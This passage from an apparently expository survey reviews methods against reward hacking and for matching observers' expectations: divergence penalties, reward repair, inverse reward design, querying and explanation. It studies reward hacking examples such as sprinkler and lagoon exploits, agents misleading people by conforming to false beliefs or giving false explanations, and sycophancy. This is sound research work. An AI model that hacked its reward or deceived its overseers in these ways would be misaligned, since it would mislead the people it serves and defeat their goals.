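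The office robot's loophole, compromise and expected routes have stated rewards of 10, 7 and 2. If the robot must pick one route, a floor of 90% of the best reward allows only the loophole. A floor of 70% also allows the compromise, which the robot then takes. It takes the expected route only if the floor is 20% or lower. A high floor therefore forces the robot to exploit a faulty reward. Hanni and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that unsafe behaviour earns a low return in the agent's own model.

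A floor also doesn't account for how much expectedness the agent gains by giving up reward. Suppose two routes earn 9 and 7, and the manager gives them probabilities of 0.30 and 0.31. With a floor of 7, the robot gives up two points for a 0.01 increase in probability that nobody would notice. With a weight of $\lambda = 2$, the extra expectedness is worth only 0.07 points, so the robot keeps the better route. A weight limits how much reward the agent gives up for each gain in expectedness, while a floor limits the total it gives up.

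If the robot can mix routes, a floor and a weight can produce the same behaviour in any one task. At $\lambda = 2$, the robot's mixture had an average stated reward of 6.6. It would choose the same mixture if it had to average at least 6.6 while staying as close as possible to the manager's probabilities. The two methods differ when the task changes. If the designer multiplies all the rewards by ten, she has to change the weight but can keep a floor of 66% of the best return. If she adds 100 to every route's reward, the weight still works, but a 90% floor now allows all three routes. If the best possible return is −10, a 90% floor requires −9, which no policy can achieve.

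Hanni and colleagues suggest estimating $\delta$ from the task. In a simulated world with a cliff, the best route earns 94 and the longest sensible detour earns 90, so they would start with a floor of 90/94, or about 0.957.

In the later *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, Hanni and colleagues extend this approach to agents that learn. They replace Gong and Zhang's $\lambda$, which they say takes careful trial and error to set, with a minimum task return. They also add separate limits on safety costs, so the designer needn't assume that dangerous behaviour earns little reward. In their example, a passenger expects a car to merge onto a highway as fast as it can, but the car's objective is to save energy by waiting for a large gap. The compromise is to speed up and slow down until a moderate gap appears, while keeping a minimum distance from the cars in front and behind. They report that the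 method satisfied these constraints in simulations and on a physical robot.

### Reward hacking relative to a reference policy

A designer who distrusts the stated reward can have the agent pursue it while requiring the agent to stay close to a reference policy, such as the way people already do the task. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base this approach on a new definition of reward hacking. They consider Skalse and colleagues' definition too restrictive because it accepts almost no realistic proxy.

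They start from the premise that designers write rewards with some typical behaviour in mind. For example, average speed seems a good measure of traffic flow because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. Let $\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)$ be the share of its time that the reference policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. The stated reward $\tilde R$ is a *correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward $R$ over states and actions drawn from $\mu_{\text{ref}}$.

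Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ trained on this proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy:

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)$$

Cars that block the on-ramp meet this definition of reward hacking. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation between speed and short commutes is no evidence of what happens if they do. An agent that does only slightly better than the reference policy isn't hacking its reward under this definition, even if it could have done much better.

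Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower bound on how much the agent improves the true reward:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The left side is the improvement in true reward over the reference policy. The first term in the brackets is the improvement in stated reward. Both are in standard deviations ($\sigma$), measured under the reference policy. These returns are averages per step. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how differently the two policies spend their time:

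$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1$$

It is zero if they spend their time identically, and it grows quickly when the agent spends time where the reference policy rarely goes.

The bound holds because the stated reward has two parts. In standard units, it equals $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the reference policy. The agent can raise the stated reward through either part, but it can't raise the remainder's average by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any increase in the stated reward beyond what the remainder can contribute must come from the true reward.

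For example, if the correlation is 0.8, then $\sqrt{1-r^2} = 0.6$. An agent whose stated reward is 0.9 standard deviations above the reference policy's, with a $\chi^2$ of 1, has improved the true reward by at least $(0.9 - 0.6)/0.8 \approx 0.38$ standard deviations. Another agent's stated reward is 1.1 standard deviations above the reference policy's, but its $\chi^2$ is 4. Its bound is $(1.1 - 1.2)/0.8 \approx -0.13$, so it may have lowered the true reward.

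An agent can make the right side as large as possible by maximizing

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The penalty is smaller when the proxy is better. Unlike Gong and Zhang's weight, this $\lambda$ comes from a formula, but the designer has to know the correlation to use it. She might estimate the correlation by asking people to judge a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. The bound also doesn't guarantee that training will find an improvement.

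### Visited states and action choices

Companies that train language models with RLHF commonly penalize a model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. They measure how far it has moved by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two versions' action choices. Laidlaw and colleagues compare the states the two policies visit as well as their actions, because small changes in action can add up to large differences in the states visited.

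In an insulin-dosing task, the stated reward puts too much emphasis on saving money, so the agent gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy does. Each dose looks almost normal, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on action choices stays small because each dose changes so little, while a penalty on visited states increases. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action choices can provide a bound like theirs. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they can differ for agents that use tools over many steps, such as coding agents.

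An agent can't easily calculate how often it visits each state, so the researchers train a second neural network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the reference policy's. The penalty is larger when the network can distinguish them more confidently.

They tested the penalties on Pan and colleagues' traffic, COVID-19 and insulin tasks, and on two others. In one, a language model learned from a small reward model, and a larger reward model served as the true reward. In the other, a robot watered tomatoes on a grid but also earned reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared watered. The table gives the median true return over five training runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

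| Training | Traffic | COVID-19 | Insulin | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Stated reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on action choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on action choices | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on visited states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
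| χ² penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the reference policy on every task. On the insulin task, penalties on action choices prevented most of the loss but left the agent slightly below the reference policy, while penalties on visited states and actions did almost as well as training on the true reward. These results are somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty weight by looking at the true reward, which a designer normally can't do. They found that penalties on visited states worked over a wider range of weights than penalties on action choices, so a good weight should be easier to choose.

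### Rare but extreme departures

A penalty on average divergence can still let the agent do something extreme now and then. Suppose the agent spends 10% of its time in a state where the reference policy spends 1%, and both spend the rest of their time in one other state. The KL divergence is 0.14 and $\chi^2$ is 0.82. If the reference policy spends only 0.01% of its time in the first state, the KL divergence rises to 0.60, but $\chi^2$ rises to almost 100. Even a penalty on the square root of $\chi^2$ becomes eleven times as large, while the KL penalty becomes only about four times as large.

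With a KL penalty and $\lambda = 2$, raising the loophole's stated reward from 10 to 20 increased the office robot's use of it from 11% to 95%. With a penalty of $2\sqrt{\chi^2}$ and the manager's probabilities as the reference, the same change would increase the robot's use of the loophole from about 5% to about 15%.

That is still a lot if the loophole is dangerous. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound also concerns the average reward, so an agent can satisfy it while causing a disaster in one run in a thousand, as long as it does a little better in the others. In theory, $\chi^2$ is infinite if the agent ever does something the reference policy never does. But the network that estimates $\chi^2$ has few examples of very rare states to learn from, so it may be least accurate in those states, where accuracy matters most. The safety limits in Safe Explicable Policy Search apply to expected costs,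 so they too can allow a rare disaster unless the designer gives it a very high cost. To rule out an action completely, the designer must remove it from the agent's options.

### When a reference policy matches what people expect

A reference policy can represent the observer's expectation if she has watched the agent follow that policy and thinks the agent will keep following it. Someone who has often seen a drone fly in good weather probably expects it to keep flying the same way. But a reference policy often comes from human behaviour, as in the traffic task, and people may not expect a machine to behave as they do. Dragan and Srinivasa's participants expected a straight reach from a human arm but not from the robot HERB.

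What people do can also differ from what they approve of. Suppose most drivers on a road go ten kilometres an hour over the limit. A passenger may predict that a self-driving car will keep to the limit, and in rain she may approve only of a lower speed. A car that stays close to human driving will then surprise and frighten her.

A policy that the observer knows well can stop matching her expectation when the dynamics change. A penalty for departing from how a drone's usual policy behaves in heavy wind would treat drifting off course as normal, but an observer indoors would still expect a straight flight. Such a penalty never requires the agent to imitate something impossible, though, because the reference policy operates in the same world as the agent.

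A reference policy learned from people also copies their mistakes. One based on the woman at the stairwell would always take the long route. An agent that does the same isn't hacking its reward by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because it does no worse than the reference policy. The limit still lets an agent improve on people. In the traffic task, the agent roughly halved the losses of the human-like reference policy. But an agent can improve only by doing more often what the reference policy already does sometimes. If the woman never takes the short route, $\chi^2$ is infinite for any agent that does.

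For the same reason, a tight limit can prevent good surprises, such as AlphaGo's move on the fifth line. Laidlaw and colleagues' formula partly avoids this problem because the penalty disappears if the stated reward is perfectly correlated with the true one. In Go, the designers want the program to win and the reward measures exactly that, so they have no reason to limit the program. On the COVID-19 task, where the proxy left out the political downsides of restrictions, the best penalized agent in the table scored −11.17, while training on the true reward achieved −2.65. To close such a gap safely, the agent needs to learn which departures are good.

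### Repairing the reward with comparisons

A person can supply this information by comparing the agent's behaviour with the reference policy's. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such comparisons to correct the stated reward. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, adds a learned correction $g$ to each step's reward:

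$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{stated}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. The correction starts at zero. In each round, the agent trains on the current reward, and a person compares some of its runs with runs of the reference policy. A neural network then adjusts $g$ to fit all her answers so far, and the agent trains again. The reference policy can be quite poor, because here it serves only as a comparison and doesn't limit the agent.

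Suppose a boat scores 20 by circling in a lagoon, while the reference policy finishes the race slowly and scores 12. The person prefers the slow finish, and the network could fit that preference by adding more than 8 points to the slow run or subtracting more than 8 from the circling. Adding points would also reward the reference policy's clumsy steering, so the method favours subtracting from the circling. When the stated reward already ranks two runs correctly, the method keeps the correction close to zero. It weakens both tendencies over the rounds, in case the stated reward is too low somewhere instead of too high.

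Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the same traffic, COVID-19, insulin and tomato tasks, with weaker reference policies. For instance, the insulin policy copied a few expert demonstrations, and the tomato policy watered only some of the plants. Agents trained on the repaired rewards outperformed the reference policy on all four tasks. With the full number of comparisons, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and limiting the agent's divergence from the reference policy. After two rounds of corrections, it was well ahead on every task except traffic, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. It still performed well when the reference policy acted at random.

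Both the choice of comparisons and the preference for subtracting reward mattered. A rival method that also learned a correction, but didn't compare the agent with the reference policy, often failed to find the right correction even with many comparisons. Fitting $g$ in the usual way, without the preference for subtracting reward, made the corrected reward too high for the reference policy's poor actions and training less stable. The results come from only three training runs per method. On the insulin task, much longer training on the repaired reward lowered the true return, so that reward still had some faults.

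The researchers also prove that once another round of comparisons no longer changes the agent's policy, that policy does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the person makes no mistakes and judges each run by how far its actions fall short of the best ones. The experiments used a simulated person who judged runs by their total true reward and sometimes, at random, chose the worse one.

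Real people would find these comparisons harder, since an insulin run has 5,760 steps. Their mistakes would not be purely random. For example, an evaluator might mistake a robot hand in front of the camera for a grasp, and prefer that clip to one in which the robot tries to grasp the object and fails. The method would then subtract reward from the real attempt, even if the original reward was sound.

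## Asking and explaining instead of compromising

An agent can treat its stated reward and a person's expectation as evidence of her goal, instead of taking both as given and looking for behaviour somewhere in between. She wrote the reward because she thought it would produce the result she wanted, and she usually expects certain behaviour for the same reason. If the two conflict, the agent can ask her what she wants or tell her something she doesn't know.

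### The reward and the expectation as evidence

Take the office robot that earns a reward when a parcel's tag registers. Suppose it considers two goals equally likely at first: the manager wants people to receive their parcels, or she only wants the tags to register. If she wants parcels received, there is a 50% chance that she would write this reward as a convenient stand-in, and a 70% chance that she would expect the robot to use the main corridor. If she only wants registered tags, the chances are 90% and 5%, because she knows that the tag reader in the loading bay is faster. The probability that she wants parcels received is then

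$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.89$$

The probability would be only 36% based on the reward alone. Her expectation raises it because she knows about the tag reader and still expects the corridor. If she had never heard of the reader, she would expect the corridor whichever goal she had, and the probability would stay at 36%. The robot therefore has to know what she believes before it can use her expectation as evidence.

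*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) applies this kind of reasoning to the stated reward. The agent receives the reward and a model of the environment the designer had in mind, and works out how likely each possible true reward is. The key assumption, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes it, is that designers tend to choose a reward that leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment. With noisy rationality, the chance that a designer whose true reward is $r^*$ writes the reward $\tilde r$ is

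$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto e^{\beta V}$$

where $V$ is the value, judged by $r^*$, of the behaviour that $\tilde r$ produces in the intended environment.

Suppose a designer wrote a reward of −1 per step for a robot, with a tiled building in mind, but the robot now works in a building with a strip of wet cement. The designer may mind a step on cement no more than a step on tiles, or may consider it as bad as −100. The intended building had no cement, so the stated reward is equally good evidence for both possibilities. If the robot thought them equally likely beforehand, a step on cement is worth −50.5 on average, and the robot should accept a six-step detour to avoid it, whereas a robot that took the reward literally would walk straight through.

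*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that this approach reduced reward hacking in experiments. The agent becomes cautious in situations the designer hadn't considered, and it can ask about the ones where it is most uncertain. But caution also makes it avoid unfamiliar things that are harmless or useful. The approach also assumes that the designer understands the intended environment, and the supervisor with the mixed-up switches doesn't.

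### Expectation Alignment

Mechergui and Sreedharan built Expectation Alignment for people who misunderstand the environment. It represents what a person is counting on as an expectation set. Each item in the set names some states $S_e$, a relation such as "more than" or "equal to", and a number $k$ between 0 and 1. A policy satisfies the item if

$$\sum_{s \in S_e} x^{\pi}(s) \ \text{ stands in that relation to } \ k$$

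Here $x^\pi(s)$ is how often the policy visits state $s$, with later visits counting for less. A supervisor who wants a robot to reach the loading dock without entering the laboratory expects this frequency to be more than 0 for the dock and equal to 0 for the laboratory.

Mechergui and Sreedharan use such a list as a mathematical description of what the person wants to happen, and they don't expect anyone to carry it in their head. They explain that she writes a reward instead of handing over the list because the list may be very long, while a reward can be written in a few lines of code. She may also leave states off the list because she wrongly thinks they are impossible, such as the robot jumping onto a table.

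The remaining definitions compare the person's picture of the task with the real one:

- A reward is *human-sufficient* if every policy that she thinks the agent might choose would satisfy all her expectations, under the dynamics she believes in.
- A human-sufficient reward is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal for it in reality violates at least one of her expectations.
- A policy is *expectation-aligned* if it satisfies all her expectations under the real dynamics.

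A person can misspecify a reward because she has false beliefs about the world or the agent, or because she reasons badly about what the reward will lead to. The participant in Booth and colleagues' study whose agent drank forever made the second kind of mistake. The definitions don't cover a person who has the right reward in mind but mistypes it in the code.

### The two switches and Theorem 1

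In the example with the switches, suppose the supervisor believes that the left switch leads to the safe state and the right one to the unsafe state, when it is really the other way round. She can reward only the pressing of a switch. That leaves three kinds of reward:

| Reward | What she predicts | What really happens |
|---|---|---|
| More for the left switch | Safe state | Unsafe state |
| More for the right switch | Unsafe state | Safe state |
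| The same for both | Either state | Either state |

She will accept only the reward in the first row, which sends the agent to the unsafe state. A tie doesn't help. She would accept it if she thought the agent always presses the left switch when the rewards are equal, but pressing left is also one of the optimal policies in reality, so the reward is misspecified.

This example proves Mechergui and Sreedharan's Theorem 1, that for some combinations of real dynamics, believed dynamics and expectations, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. They conclude that it makes no sense to look for one true reward function that holds in both the person's model and the real world, and that this rules out methods such as inverse reward design.

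That conclusion seems too strong, because the proof works only if the supervisor can't reward arrival in the safe state. If a task has one destination and a finite list of states to avoid, and is possible under both the real and the imagined dynamics, a reward on states always works. It assigns a positive value to the destination and a large enough penalty to each forbidden state. All of Mechergui and Sreedharan's test problems have this form. With several destinations, a reward on states may fail, because the agent receives the reward on every visit and may do best by staying at one destination.

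How inverse reward design handles the switches depends on which possible true rewards its designer includes. If these are only rewards for pressing switches, the agent will press the left one and end up in the unsafe state, as the theorem implies. If they also include rewards for outcomes, the agent can explain the stated reward in two ways: the supervisor likes the left switch, or she likes the safe state and thinks the left switch leads there. People rarely care about switches for their own sake, so a sensible agent would favour the second explanation and press the right-hand switch.

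To do this, the agent has to know that she has the switches mixed up. If it assumes that she understands them, it will read her reward for the left switch as a wish to reach the unsafe state. Expectation Alignment also requires knowledge of her beliefs, so this requirement doesn't put inverse reward design at a disadvantage. The theorem supports looking for goals among outcomes more strongly than it supports giving up on reward functions.

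### An agent that asks

Mechergui and Sreedharan also propose an algorithm for finding an expectation-aligned policy. It assumes that the agent knows the person's beliefs about the dynamics, and that all her expectations are about states to visit or states to avoid. The agent doesn't know which states these are, so it works them out from the stated reward:

1. It finds every policy that is optimal for the stated reward under the dynamics the person believes in.
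2. It lists the states that none of these policies visits. She may have forbidden any of them.
3. It lists the states that all of these policies visit. She may want the agent to visit any of them.
4. It looks for a policy that, in the real world, avoids everything on the first list and visits everything on the second. If it finds one, it uses that policy and asks nothing.
5. Otherwise, it asks her about the states that cause the conflict: "do I need to avoid this?" or "do I need to visit this?"
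6. It turns each "yes" into a strict requirement, removes the state from the list after each "no", and tries again.

The lists are longer than necessary, but they leave nothing out if she chose her reward carefully. If an optimal policy in her model visited a forbidden state, she would have noticed and written a different reward.

Steps 4 and 5 use a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. The agent chooses visit frequencies $x$ that are possible under the real dynamics, and minimizes the total violation $\sum d$ subject to

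$$x(s_i) = d_i, \qquad x(s_j) + d_j \ge \varepsilon, \qquad d \ge 0$$

Here $s_i$ is any state she may have forbidden, $s_j$ is any state she may want visited, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. (The paper uses 0 instead of $\varepsilon$, but every policy would meet that condition.) If all the violations are zero, the policy is guaranteed to satisfy her. Otherwise, the agent should ask her about the states with positive violations.

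Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching a desk and loses 1 per step. Its supervisor thinks the shortest way is through the kitchen, but the kitchen door is locked. The other routes go through the lobby and the archive, and the archive route is slightly longer. In her model the best policy passes through the kitchen, so the kitchen is on the list of states she may want visited, and the lobby and archive are on the list she may have forbidden. The robot asks whether it has to visit the kitchen, and she says no. It asks whether it must avoid the lobby, and she says yes, because visitors wait there. It then asks about the archive, and she says it's fine to go through. Her reward contained nothing about visitors, so a robot that took the shortest open route would have gone through the lobby.

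Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, each with a person who was wrong about something, such as a moving walkway or the position of obstacles. The table gives averages for the largest grid of each kind. The last column shows results for a modified version of inverse reward design, which asked no questions and instead rewarded every state on the list of possible goals and penalized every state on the list of possibly forbidden ones.

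| Task | Grid | Questions asked | Time in seconds | Expectations violated without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.25 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.75 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.44 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.44 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.42 |

The algorithm never chooses a policy that violates an expectation, if its assumptions hold. On an 11 × 11 grid, it asked about only a small share of the 121 states. Minimax-regret querying, an older method that also asks questions, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

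The comparison shows that asking helps, but it provides little evidence about inverse reward design. The modified version left out the step that makes the original cautious, which is working out how likely each possible reward is to be the true one. The questions also went to a program that always had the right answer.

### What the questions can miss

The algorithm treats anything the person should have foreseen as acceptable to her. Suppose a vacuum cleaner's owner rewards it for having the floor clean by seven, and the best policy in her own model is to run at three in the morning. The algorithm rules out the possibility that she forbids this, so the vacuum runs at three without asking. But she may not have thought about when it would run.

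An extension in the paper's appendix would reduce this problem by allowing for a person who considered policies that were good but not quite the best. Any state that at least one of these policies avoids might then be forbidden. If running at six is nearly as good as running at three, the agent no longer assumes that she consents to three o'clock. But the lists get longer, so the agent may have to ask many more questions.

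Her answers also have to be right, because a mistaken "yes" becomes a strict requirement. The questions are about outcomes, which helps. The supervisor who has the switches mixed up would answer wrongly if asked which switch to press, but correctly if asked whether to avoid the unsafe state. Outcomes aren't always so easy to judge, though. Deciding whether a robot may enter a room requires knowing what is in it.

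In the switch example, the algorithm doesn't need to ask any questions. In the supervisor's model, the best policy visits the safe state and avoids the unsafe one, and the agent can do both by pressing the correct switch. But she will see it press the switch she believes is wrong, and she may well stop it. She would be right to do so if the agent were the one with the false belief. The agent should tell her about the switches before it presses anything.

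### Explaining until the plan makes sense

Model reconciliation is a method for choosing what to tell the observer. The agent compares its own model of the task with the model it thinks the observer has, and corrects the observer's model until the agent's plan is the best one under both models. A correction can concern the current state of the world, what an action does, or the agent's goal. The agent can leave many differences uncorrected because they don't affect the plan.

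Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine this with conforming. Their agent chooses a plan $\pi$ and an explanation $\mathcal{E}$ that minimize

$$|\mathcal{E}| + \alpha\,\big(C(\pi) - C^*\big)$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of corrections, $C(\pi)$ is the plan's real cost and $C^*$ is the cost of the best plan. The plan must be possible in reality and optimal in the person's corrected model. With a high $\alpha$ the agent does what is best and explains as much as necessary. With $\alpha = 0$ it picks whichever plan needs the least explanation.

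Their example is a robot searching a damaged building on behalf of a commander outside, whose map dates from before the disaster. The route she expects is blocked. The robot can clear some rubble and take a similar route, which requires one correction to tell her that the expected passage is closed. Or it can take a much easier route through two collapsed walls, which requires three corrections because she also has to learn about both openings. Every workable plan needs an explanation, so an agent that could only conform to her expectations would leave her puzzled.

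In Chakraborti and colleagues' study with people, the best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Balanced plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, and plans that fitted the person's map had a cost of 16 and needed none. If we treat these averages as a single task, the three scores are $2.5$, $1 + 3\alpha$ and $10.5\alpha$. The agent conforms if $\alpha$ is below about 0.13, compromises if it is between that and 0.5, and follows the best plan and explains it if $\alpha$ is higher. Like $\lambda$, the weight $\alpha$ determines how much performance the agent gives up, but here the agent gives it up for a shorter explanation, and whichever plan it picks should make sense to the person by the end.

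The search for the right explanation starts from the person's model and corrects one fact at a time. It must solve a new planning problem for each combination of corrections. With two differences between the models, this took between 1 and 45 seconds on six test problems. With ten, it took between 53 seconds and an hour and a half.

*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) avoids this search by making explanations part of the plan. Telling the commander that a path is clear becomes an action like any other, with a cost and conditions on when the robot can do it. The robot can also correct her beliefs through ordinary actions, just as people often demonstrate a skill instead of describing it first. The paper proves that finding a valid plan of this kind is in the same complexity class as ordinary planning.

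### When people ask for explanations

Chakraborti and colleagues had 27 people play the commander. Each person saw 12 maps, each with a plan drawn on it, and had to say whether the plan was the best possible. They knew the robot's map might differ from theirs and could ask for an explanation, which listed changes to their map.

People asked for an explanation much less often when the plan fitted their own map. They asked about balanced plans roughly as often as about the robot's best plans, since both looked wrong to them. In this test, the compromise made explanations shorter but no less necessary. The evidence is weak because only 25 of the cases involved a balanced plan.

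About a third of the time, participants asked for an explanation even though the plan was already optimal on their own map. The scoring encouraged this, because they earned 50 points for a correct verdict, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost only 5 for requesting an explanation. Asking was therefore worthwhile if it raised their chance of being right by more than about seven percentage points. Participants also believed that they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible plan.

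But the rules can't be the whole reason, because someone who immediately saw that the plan was best would have gained nothing by asking. People don't work out the best route on a map the way a computer does. An agent that assumes a person expects the plan that is optimal given her beliefs will therefore sometimes surprise her, even when it has her beliefs exactly right.

Participants also seemed to fall into two groups, one that often asked for explanations and one that rarely did. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that the agent should learn $\alpha$ for each person and consider how hard an explanation is to understand as well as how long it is.

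### Expectations that change as the agent acts

An observer learns by watching the agent, but methods that score expectedness usually treat her beliefs as fixed while it acts. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) describes a robot that has to bring four valuables out of a burning building. The robot is sensitive to heat, but its supervisor doesn't know this, so she expects it to take the shortest path. If it starts by going round a long corridor near the fire, she will probably guess that it avoids heat and expect detours from then on. The robot's optimal plan would later cross a short passage next to the fire, which would confuse her. A slightly less efficient plan avoids that passage too, which fits what she has just learned.

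To find such plans, Hanni and Zhang score each action by what the observer believes at that moment:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{M} b_t(M)\, P(a_t \mid M)$$

Here $M$ is a model she might have of the robot, $b_t(M)$ is how likely she thinks $M$ is at step $t$, and $P(a_t \mid M)$ is the probability of the robot's next action under $M$. The robot maximizes this score minus a weight times the cost of the plan.

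They tested the idea with a taxi that had to bring four guests to a convention centre. Distant guests paid double. Picking up only those guests would earn the most in light traffic but lose money in heavy traffic. Participants were told that it was early morning, which suggested light traffic, but the traffic was actually heavy.

A simple version of the calculation shows how the taxi's choices could change what participants expect it to do next. Suppose a participant thinks light traffic is 80% likely, and that the taxi would choose a nearby guest 10% of the time in light traffic and 70% of the time in heavy traffic. At first, she thinks there is a 22% chance that the taxi will choose a nearby guest. After it picks up one nearby guest, she lowers the probability of light traffic to 36% and raises the chance that the next guest will be nearby to 48%. After it picks up two, the probability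 of light traffic is 8% and the chance of another nearby guest is 65%.

Sixty people took part, 20 for each of three schedules. They saw the taxi's choices one at a time and, after each one, said what they thought the traffic was like.

| Schedule | Guests | Payoff | What participants concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest payoff | Two far, two near, alternating | 5.2 | Mixed answers |
| Fits the initial belief | Four far | −2.4 | Light traffic, which was false |
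| Allows for changing beliefs | One far, then three near | 4.2 | Heavy traffic, which was true |

The schedule that matched people's initial beliefs had the lowest payoff and left them with the wrong idea of the situation. The schedule that accounted for their learning had a payoff one point below the highest, and people understood the situation by the end. They also found it less demanding to follow than the highest-payoff schedule (p = 0.016). The evidence that it was less demanding than the schedule matching their initial beliefs was weaker (p = 0.064).

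The study used a single task with one schedule of each kind. The repeated questions about traffic may also have made participants think harder about it than a real supervisor would. A taxi that can send messages could have told participants that the traffic was heavy. Teaching through action is most useful when the agent can't talk to the person or the person is too busy to listen.

### Honesty

The conforming taxi misled people without making any false statements. Lang and colleagues use a definition of deception that doesn't require intent. An agent that earns reward for looking normal can easily meet this definition, because looking normal to someone with a false belief often means acting as if the belief were true.

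When an agent conforms to a person's mistaken belief, the harm depends on what she does with that belief afterwards. If a robot takes the long way round a stairwell because she thinks the dry floor is slippery, she loses a few seconds. If a car brakes on sleet because its passenger expects it to, she may conclude that brakes work well on sleet and rely on them when she drives herself. The car could still brake first to avoid alarming her, without deceiving her, if it also told her that braking does little on this road.

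Explanations can mislead as well. In Chakraborti and colleagues' method, every correction brings the person's model closer to the agent's, so the agent tells her only what it takes to be true. But it stops as soon as its plan makes sense to her, and the shortest explanation of a plan may leave out the facts that matter most for her other decisions. A commander who learns only that one passage is closed doesn't learn that two walls have collapsed, which she would need to know before sending people into the building.

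If explanations weren't restricted to true corrections, the shortest one could be a lie. The robot that prefers the route through the collapsed walls needs three true corrections to justify it, but a single false claim about a fire might work as well. Sreedharan and colleagues devote a chapter of *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* to using the technique to deceive. They warn that an agent able to change people's mental models can also manipulate them, and they doubt whether we want AI systems to tell even white lies.

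A true explanation can also hide a faulty reward. The office robot could tell its manager that the tag reader in the loading bay registers parcels fastest, and she might approve the route without realizing that nobody receives the parcels. If it also told her that its goal is to get tags registered, she would be more likely to notice the mistake and correct the reward. An agent that explains its plan should therefore state its goal too, even if the person seems satisfied without it.

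An observer's satisfaction is a poor measure of an explanation, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators were often satisfied by well-argued wrong answers. Hanni and Zhang used a better measure. They asked participants what they believed about the traffic and could compare the answers with the truth. A designer could also ask people to predict what the agent will do in a new situation, or show them a mix of good and bad plans and count how many of the bad ones they reject.

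### What users expect from language models

People who use language models often express their expectations only after the model has disappointed them. In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test called ExpectBench from such cases. (Despite its title, the paper is unrelated to Mechergui and Sreedharan's framework.) From 4.8 million real conversations, they picked 12,000 in which the user's later messages showed what the first answer had lacked, and extracted 34,876 expectations, about three per conversation. The model being tested answers the user's first message, and GPT-4o scores the answer from 1 to 5 on each expectation.

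GPT-4o itself scored highest of the six models tested, with an average of 2.72, and the others scored between 2.00 and 2.69. The models did best on coherence and consistency, and worst on versatility, practicality and compliance with the user's constraints. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other five models have only seven to nine billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

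The low scores also come partly from how Li and colleagues built the test, which covers only things that an earlier model's answer had left out. Some of the expectations may not have existed when the user wrote the first message. For example, a user who asks for a sadder ending to a story may not have known she wanted one until she read the happy ending.

Li and colleagues also asked the models to predict users' expectations from the first message alone. Even with ten guesses per message, the best model covered only about 40% of those expectations. The researchers then trained a small add-on that passes the model a representation of what the user probably expects. It raised one model's score from 2.17 to 2.37 and another's from 2.39 to 2.50, but most of the gap remained. A model that can't guess what a user wants could ask about length, audience or purpose before it answers, though the study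 didn't test this.

A high score on ExpectBench would show that a model gives users what they would otherwise have had to request, which saves them time. It wouldn't show that the answers are true, because none of the ten categories of expectation that Li and colleagues identified is about accuracy. If a user's next message would ask for more evidence for a false claim, a model can meet her expectation by supplying that evidence in its first answer, as a sycophantic model would. A model that tells her the claim is false may score lower even while serving her better.
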